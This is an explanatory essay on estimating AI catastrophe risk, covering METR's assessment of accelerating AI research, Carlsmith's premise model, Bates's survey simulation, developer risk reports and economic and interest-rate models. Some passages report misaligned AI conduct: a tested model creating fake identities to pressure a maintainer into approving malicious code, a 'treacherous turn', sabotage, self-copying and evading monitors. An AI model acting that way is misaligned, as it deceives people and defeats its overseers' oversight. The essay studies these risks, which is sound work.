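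The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for runaway acceleration rests on weak assumptions about growth. One reason is that ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow stage can hold up an entire process, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest, steady gains in performance, as in computer chess. These are good reasons not to take acceleration for granted. But the chip example also supports the case for acceleration, because the doubling continued as long as companies could find more researchers, and AI might supply research labour much faster than universities do.

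The most direct evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation.

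The public evidence is mainly an index that combines scores on many tests. By this measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

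A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

- Capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
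- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
- Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the calculation, although self-reports are weak evidence. In the calculation, bottlenecks are so strong that researchers who work ten times as fast only double the rate of progress.

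Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment similarly (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models do not. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of this.

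METR's assessment makes it hard to argue that AI can't substantially speed up AI research. It doesn't show whether the speed-up will compound. Progress at twice the old rate could keep accelerating, level off or slow down as the easy discoveries run out. The assessment also has little bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, which they say would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A high rate of progress also doesn't mean that today's models are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

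### Whether early failures would prompt correction

Many people who expect ordinary outcomes think that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, and that people will learn from the small failures. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) attribute this view to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. Shah pointed out that once people noticed that AI systems could be unfair, researchers did a great deal of work on fairness. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how it will fail, so waiting for trouble before preparing for it risks acting too late.

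Other technologies offer some support for Shah. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new automatic trading pauses. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how computer worms that did billions of dollars of damage led to better software updates and rewards for people who report flaws. Defenders also adopted automated tools for finding vulnerabilities, even though attackers could use the same tools.

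This kind of learning requires early failures that people survive and that resemble later ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe after the fact. It also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training and reveals different priorities once it is powerful enough, so it might give no useful warning. Learning also takes time. If a legislature took five years to pass a law, AI capability would meanwhile double three times in the slow example above and all ten times in the fast one.

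Recent incidents include some of the low-harm warnings that optimists hope for. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI said that it had fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified this. People do find and repair problems, but it is less clear that these repairs would work on a system much better at hiding its behaviour.

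Kapoor and Narayanan don't assume that correction is automatic, so they want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For biological attacks, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because an attacker advised by AI still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. They prefer this to restricting access to models, which they think would help for a few months at most before competitors caught up. But they concede that the American government has done little so far, which would mean that some of the defences meant to keep outcomes ordinary have been proposed but not put in place.

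### Which past events are a fair comparison

The history of electricity and computers suggests that AGI would bring decades of gradual change, with people in charge throughout. Smartphones spread within years, which suggests that adoption could be much faster. Someone who thinks AGI will pursue its own goals may prefer to compare it to a more capable species, whose arrival could affect people roughly as people have affected other animals. The first two comparisons are about how a useful tool spreads, and the third is about who ends up in control. None of the earlier tools could do most of the research needed to improve itself, so they will be a weaker guide if AI becomes able to.

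Past predictions of doom and utopia have a poor record. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Neither came true. These failures are a reason to distrust confident predictions of extremes, although examples chosen because they were wrong can't show how often such predictions fail. A correct prediction of extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would be left to write it down, but correct predictions of utopia or of smaller disasters could.

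Civilisation has survived every technology so far, but concluding from this that the risk from AGI is negligible requires an assumption about which technologies are comparable to it. Suppose someone lists 50 major technologies, none of which ended civilisation. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary success, which gives the next technology a 1 in 52 chance of ending civilisation, or about 2%. Someone who lists 5,000 inventions instead gets 0.02%. The longer list lowers the estimate a hundredfold, but the added inventions are informative only if AGI resembles them in relevant ways. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy think history is a poor basis for any prediction about AI. If they are right, the record of past technologies offers little reassurance about AGI, but that is not evidence that AGI will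 be catastrophic.

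## Models that break an AI catastrophe into steps

One way to estimate a risk that has no track record is to list the events that would have to happen, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident in much the same way, but they have failure records for pumps and valves. For AI, the probabilities are personal judgements. The result also depends on which steps the modeller lists, how the steps are related, and how people average their uncertainty about them.

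### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems with badly chosen objectives gain power over people and keep it. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

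Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities through that row.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
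| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed.

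The model helps locate disagreements. Someone who is certain that APS systems will arrive and that people will want them can put 100% in the first two rows and keep Carlsmith's other figures. The total is then 9.9%, almost twice the original, although this person agrees with Carlsmith about how hard the systems are to control. Other researchers have used Carlsmith's premises to organise evidence, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to the premises.

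The total is much less stable than it looks in the table. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith entered low-end and high-end values for the premises. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He also had general doubts, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

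### Whether long chains push estimates down

Yudkowsky calls one misuse of such models the "multiple-stage fallacy". A person can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. For example, if an event has ten preconditions that are all certain to be met, a cautious forecaster who gives each one a 90% chance and multiplies them will put the event's probability at about 35%.

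Carlsmith discusses this problem along with two others. People find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may underestimate how closely the premises are related. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a developer might release a dangerous system by accident, even though nobody would have found it attractive to use. If the individual probabilities are right, the 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe.

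In reply, Carlsmith points out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true, and that some events do have many preconditions. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

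A survey of other people provides a slightly better check. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, asked 42 readers of websites where people often discuss AI risk to estimate the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AGI. They answered both directly and step by step, using a version of Carlsmith's model. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, and multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Using the steps lowered the estimate by a fifth to a quarter. The fallacy would have this effect, but the direct answers may also include catastrophes that don't follow the listed steps. The difference is small compared with the disagreements about p(doom).

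The choice of which outcome to break into steps can have a larger effect. A pessimist could list six things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each a 60% chance, and conclude that survival has a probability below 5%, while an optimist could get the same figure for catastrophe by listing six things that must go wrong. Carlsmith wrote versions of his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, but they don't test the effect of this choice because they still assume that one false premise in the original argument is enough for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption because they expect catastrophe by default.

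### Replacing each probability with a distribution

Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation whose own central estimate was 15%. Bates argues that multiplying single numbers is misleading when people are very unsure of each one. The method comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen alien civilisations when calculations seem to predict many. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the puzzle mostly disappears once the calculation includes the full uncertainty about each factor, such as how often life begins. The average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a large chance that there are none.

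To apply this to AI, Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiply the six answers. Repeating this 5,000 times gave 5,000 overall risks, which Bates treats as possible worlds. In about half of these worlds the risk was below 3%. In about 5% of them it was 50% or more. The geometric mean, which comes from multiplying the values and taking a root, was about 1.6%. (Bates averaged odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and then converted the result back to a probability.)

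Low answers have more effect than high ones because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. Six steps at 60% each give a combined probability of 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% reduces the result to 0.8%, while raising it to 100% increases the result only to 7.8%. One low answer is therefore enough to put a simulated world in the low-risk group, and no single high answer can offset it.

The general pattern held in several checks. When Bates used only the self-described experts, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report, 35% to 40% of the worlds had a risk below 3%. Merging the model's six steps into four also seemed to reduce the share of very safe worlds but hardly changed the geometric mean. Bates expected better inputs from Modeling Transformative AI Risk, a project to map the steps and their connections in more detail.

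The model also assumes that humanity faces only one dangerous AGI, as Bates acknowledges. If there were ten, each with an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 26%.

Despite the essay's title, the simulation does not reduce the average risk. Because the computer picks the answer for each step independently, the mean of the 5,000 results must be close to the product of the average answers, or about 19%. A few very dangerous worlds balance the many safe ones. In the Fermi paradox, the calculation gives a number of civilisations, and the chance that this number is zero depends on the whole distribution. The AI calculation already gives the probability of a catastrophe. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 37%, the chance of a catastrophe is 19%, just as if they were sure that it was 19%.

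### When uncertainty changes the expected risk

A two-step model shows when uncertainty about the steps affects the average probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires both steps, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. The forecaster considers the two values equally likely, so each step has an average probability of 0.5.

| How the steps are related | Possible overall risks | Mean | Geometric mean |
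|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81, all equally likely | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both high or both low | 0.01 or 0.81, equally likely | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| One high whenever the other is low | always 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the steps are independent, the mean risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the forecaster would get by ignoring the uncertainty. The uncertainty spreads out the possible risks, and their median is 0.09, so most of them are well below the mean.

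If the steps move together, the expected risk rises to 0.41. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.16 when the steps move together, zero when they are independent and −0.16 when they move in opposite directions. The geometric mean is 0.09 in all three cases, so reporting only that figure would hide a more than fourfold difference in expected risk.

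The same example shows why it matters to assume that the earlier premises are true when estimating a later one. If the probabilities move together and the first step has happened, the forecaster should become 90% confident that both are high. The chance of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the chance of both steps is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. A forecaster who forgets to update uses 0.5 for the second step and gets 0.25 for both. Carlsmith's method of multiplying conditional probabilities is therefore correct even when the steps are closely related, provided that the forecaster conditions each probability on all earlier steps.

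Some steps in AI models are probably correlated. If AI systems improve very quickly, people may have less time both to test them before use and to contain them afterwards. Bates concedes that the simulation depends heavily on the steps being independent, and gives the example of AGI built by copying a human brain in software, which may arrive at a different time and also be easier to align with human values. Such correlations could raise or lower the expected risk. They could also explain some of the gap in the survey between the direct answers and the product of the averages, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others.

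### Pooling estimates and acting on them

Bates's 1.6% and the 19% average come from the same answers and differ mainly in how the estimates are pooled. The arithmetic mean is correct if the estimates describe different ways the world might be. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with 1 black ball in 100 and the other with 81. The chance of drawing a black ball is 41%, the arithmetic mean of the two urns' chances. Anyone who offered bets on black at the geometric mean of 9% would lose money on average.

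The geometric mean makes more sense if the estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence. If the right answer is 1% and two forecasters miss it by a factor of ten in opposite directions, their estimates are 0.1% and 10%, which have a geometric mean of 1% and an arithmetic mean of about 5%. Pooling odds geometrically also gives the same result whether the group pools before or after learning something new, because evidence that should double everyone's odds doubles the pooled odds too. With arithmetic pooling, the order generally matters unless the group also adjusts how much weight each forecaster gets.

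A single unusual answer can distort either mean. If nine people say 10% and one says one in a million, the geometric mean is about 3% and the arithmetic mean is 9%. If nine say one in a million and one says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 1%, nearly all of it due to one person. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else said. Bates avoided this by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. This is sensible, but it makes the geometric mean depend partly on how the analyst treats the most confident respondents.

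The answers in Bates's survey are opinions, which surely contain noise, but the simulation treats them as possible states of the world. It combines answers from up to six people into a world that perhaps none of them believes in. If the answers describe possible worlds, the arithmetic mean is the right summary. If they are mostly noise, 1.6% may be a better estimate, but then the claim that half of all worlds have a risk below 3% loses its meaning. Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and emphasizes the shape of the distribution more.

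For a single decision about whether a precaution is worth taking, the arithmetic mean of the probability estimates is generally the right average to use, because the expected loss is the mean probability times the size of the loss. Openly giving less weight to an alarming estimate one distrusts is better than choosing a different average that happens to reduce its effect.

The spread of possible risks still matters when people can learn more before they act. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, a precaution that prevents it costs 30, and the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.81. The expected loss without the precaution is 41, so the precaution is worth buying. If a study first revealed the true risk, people would buy the precaution only in the dangerous case, and the expected total cost, including any remaining risk of catastrophe, would fall from 30 to 15.5. The study would therefore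 be worth up to 14.5 units. If the risk were already known to be 0.41, the study would be worth nothing.

This supports Bates's main recommendation, to spend much more on finding out whether the world is a dangerous one. Bates thinks the most informative question is whether people could stop a misbehaving AI that already had substantial resources. Respondents as a whole gave such a system a 57% chance of disempowering humanity, while the self-described experts gave it 76%. But the recommendation assumes that researchers can answer the question in time to take precautions. Bates doesn't consider 1.6% reassuring, and compares it to being told that donating bone marrow to a stranger carries a 1.6% chance of death.

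### How developers and their reviewers treat the tail

AI companies now also publish step-by-step arguments about catastrophic risk, though they use few overall probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by mid-July, including one it used only internally. Its section on misalignment considers ways a model could misuse its access inside an organisation, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. For several kinds of misalignment, Anthropic asks roughly how likely it is, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would catch it. It answers with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can't multiply these phrases or tell how much probability the company gives to the worst cases.

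Many of the answers depend on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, a lack of observed sabotage is much less reassuring, and the monitoring may fail as well. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their failures are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. If there is a 5% chance that the model can evade all three at once, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%, or 50 times as high. Anthropic lists as limitations of its assessment that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

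Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post adds that Anthropic also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. This kind of failure is easy to leave out of a model built from steps, since such models rest on the assumption that each safeguard is in place.

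In October, METR assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

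METR had reached similar verdicts earlier in the year. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by the Claude Opus 4.6 model was very low but not negligible, but found some of the supporting claims weak. The review relied partly on the model's having been in use for weeks without a major incident, which is good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones. If each week is an independent trial, ten weeks without a major incident are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a weekly chance of one as high as 26%. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk from AI automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this.

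Someone can consistently believe that a risk is probably low and that the evidence can't rule out a higher one. But as with the averaging over different views described earlier, even a small chance that the methods have missed a large risk can account for most of the expected risk. The reviewers don't estimate that chance, and it isn't clear that anyone could defend a precise estimate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a period of months. One difficulty is that training may have taught the models only to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

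The October verdict also can't be relied on for long, because it depends mainly on the AI systems' limited capabilities. More capable systems would raise the probability of several steps at once in a model like Carlsmith's, because they would have more opportunities to do harm, hide more easily and be harder to stop.

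## Economic models and market prices

Most economic forecasts of AI leave out extreme outcomes because of their methods. A common method divides the economy into tasks, estimates which ones AI can do more cheaply, and adds up the savings. If AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy by a fifth, output rises by about 1%. Even if those tasks became free, the gain would be only about 5%. A forecaster can be very unsure of the inputs and still get a narrow range of answers that excludes extinction.

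Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, is the best-known forecast of this kind. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites it as predicting a small to moderate rise in growth. Growiec and Prettner object that the method fails once AI also does research, because each improvement then helps produce the next. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this feedback has begun, at least in AI research. The estimate doesn't show that the wider economy is growing faster, so the modest forecasts could still be right.

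### Drawing the extremes on a chart

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which charts American living standards, measured as output per person, since 1870 and shows four possible paths to 2050. Output per person has grown about 1.9% a year, and the first path continues that trend. On the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. The other two show a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and then either ends scarcity or ends humanity, in which case output falls to zero.

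Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. They preferred the path with the small boost, which would leave output per person about 3% above the old trend. This was cautious even among ordinary forecasts, since the boost was the lowest in a range given by economists at Goldman Sachs. The middle of that range, 1.5 points a year, would put output per person about 16% above the old trend after a decade, and the top, 3 points a year, would put it about 34% above.

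In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey complained that neither singularity line in Wynne and Derr's chart came from a model. That is true, and they labelled both lines hypothetical. The chart also gives no probabilities, so readers cannot calculate an average outcome from it.

Even with probabilities, output would be a poor measure of what is at stake. A 1% chance that output falls to zero lowers expected output by 1%, about as much as six months of normal growth adds. Yet few people would accept a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for six months of growth.

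Average growth forecasts can also hide what forecasters think about extremes. Two economists might both expect 2% growth if AI progresses slowly. If one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%, both have an average forecast of 2.4%. For this reason, researchers running a 2026 survey asked for growth forecasts in a rapid-progress scenario as well as overall. They recruited economists who study AI or growth, well-known economists including Nobel laureates, AI developers, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have proven accurate on short-range questions. In part of their analysis, they fitted normal curves to each person's answers. This is reasonable for studying why forecasters disagree, but the normal curve's thin tails give almost no probability to extreme growth.

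### Trading growth against extinction

Some economists have built models in which the same technology can bring both very fast growth and extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of growth. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Jones says that the risk figure is made up and serves only to illustrate the trade-off, which works as follows:

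1. US estimates of what people will pay for safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. This is roughly six times average annual consumption.
2. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption costs 6% of a year's consumption. The benefit is 10%, so people should start using the AI.
3. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and a year of life is worth more by comparison. Once it is worth ten years' consumption, the cost has risen to 10% and people should stop.
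4. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, the parameter η in Weitzman's model. If C is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln C years' consumption when η is 1, and 7C − 1 when η is 2. The first expression reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich as today, and the second when they are only 1.57 times as rich.

| Risk aversion (η) | Consumption when people should stop | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
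|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If η is 1 and the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year of using the AI brings a loss of 12% and a benefit of only 10%. Doubling a number that nobody can measure therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

Risk aversion matters so much because it determines whether there is a limit to how much wealth can improve welfare. When η is 2, a living person's welfare in this model is 7 − 1/C, and a dead person's is zero. C is 1 today, so welfare is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. People choosing between staying at today's level forever and gambling on unlimited wealth should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. In a second version of the model, consumption would grow 2% a year without AI, which makes the gamble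 less attractive and lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or about 7%. When η is 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and regards it as a reason to use higher values of η.

Longer lives raise the highest acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. If AI raises growth to 10% and η is 2, that limit is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%, because people are accepting one risk of death to reduce another. A forecaster who expects AGI to cure most diseases therefore has a much stronger reason to accept the risk than one who expects it only to make people rich.

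Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, and raises it if AI also extends lives. If wealth is unlimited and η is 2, Jones's limits on acceptable risk are about 3% without longer lives and 91% with them. The 91% limit is this high partly because Jones assumes a constant birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of at most 50%.

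These limits are the same for a 10% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the limits. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which would often be better than using the AI immediately or giving it up.

### How the assumed value of life changes the limit

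Growiec and Prettner model in more detail how an AI takeover of the main decisions in the economy could lead to either extreme. In their account, the fastest growth requires such a takeover because human decision-making would otherwise slow growth down. Afterward, people can no longer interfere with the AI's decisions. Humanity flourishes if the AI's goals suit human welfare and the AI itself corrects them when they later prove harmful. Otherwise, humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

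Different distributions can have similar values of p(doom). Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to each of four events: powerful AI arrives, it takes over if it arrives, its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they start out right, it can't correct them when problems appear later. That person's p(doom) is 19%, and their chance of the best outcome is 6%. Someone who is sure that powerful AI will arrive, gives takeover an 80% chance and gives each of the two failures a 10% chance has a p(doom) of 15% and a 65% chance of the best outcome. Growiec and Prettner chose both sets of numbers as illustrations.

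Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of immediate extinction people should accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. If future welfare is discounted at 3% a year and η is 1.5, which they consider realistic, people should accept a risk of at most 0.28%. If η is 2, the limit is about 0.001%. They conclude that people should avoid developing such AI unless it is almost completely safe.

These limits are far below Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner assume that a year of life today is worth far more. Jones chose a value that fits what people pay for safety, about six years' consumption for each year of life. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption when η is 1.5 and about 47,000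 when η is 2. The last column of the table repeats their calculation with Jones's value.

| Risk aversion (η) | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Acceptable risk still falls steeply as risk aversion rises, but the claim that almost no risk is acceptable depends on an extremely high value of life. People could defend such a value by arguing that humanity's survival is worth much more than the sum of what individuals pay for their own safety, but this would be an ethical argument, and the estimates of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner cite don't support it. The recalculated limits are within the range of researchers' p(doom) estimates, so people who agreed on the model could still disagree about whether to build AGI.

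### What interest rates can reveal

Investors trade on their expectations, so market prices might show how likely they think extreme outcomes are. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation) are the best place to look. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have no reason to. Either belief would lead people to save less and borrow more, so lenders could charge higher rates.

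In a simple standard model, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, η times expected growth, and the annual chance of extinction. If impatience is 1%, η is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3% when the chance of extinction is negligible. If everyone expected growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as the threshold for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. Share prices are harder to interpret because hopes of growth may raise them while fears of extinction lower them.

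Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates. In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They got similar results for a larger group of countries by subtracting professional forecasts of inflation from ordinary bond yields. None of this data includes growth near 30% or a serious threat of extinction, so applying the link to AGI relies on theory.

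In an earlier post, the same three economists pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that period or markets were badly wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarised the argument as saying that anyone who believes the markets should think that AGI "is not coming for some time".

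Low interest rates are much weaker evidence about small probabilities. If investors see a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, they should pay about 10% less for a bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment at the end of that period, because the payment would be useless to them if extinction occurred. This raises the bond's annual interest rate by only 0.35 percentage points. A 10% chance of enormous wealth has at most the same effect, since at worst the payment becomes worthless to investors who no longer need it. A 50% chance of either extreme would raise the rate by up to 2.3 points. Low rates can therefore show that investors don't expect AGI to transform or end the world within 30 years, but they can't rule out that investors see a 10% chance of it.

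Changes in interest rates around AI news are a more direct test of the theory, and so far they have gone in the opposite direction to its prediction. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term rates typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates again fell, including on inflation-linked bonds, and stayed lower for weeks.

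One interpretation is that the releases disappointed investors, who then lowered their growth expectations. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, call this the conventional reading but doubt that it is the full explanation. This interpretation fits badly with the later study, in which the falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast.

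AI may also make people want to save more. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a reason to build up savings, and PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI may increase demand for safe assets such as government bonds. Investors might also expect AI to improve public finances. The motive to save against poverty is also what makes a guaranteed future payment so valuable in Weitzman's dismal theorem. Fear of poverty thus lowers interest rates, while fear of extinction raises them. If AI increases both fears at once, rates might barely move even though investors expect much more extreme outcomes.

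Andrews and Farboodi say their results suggest that investors may take transformative effects seriously. The results show that AI news can affect the price of assets with no direct connection to AI companies, but they don't identify which effects investors have in mind. The sample is also small, at thirty releases.

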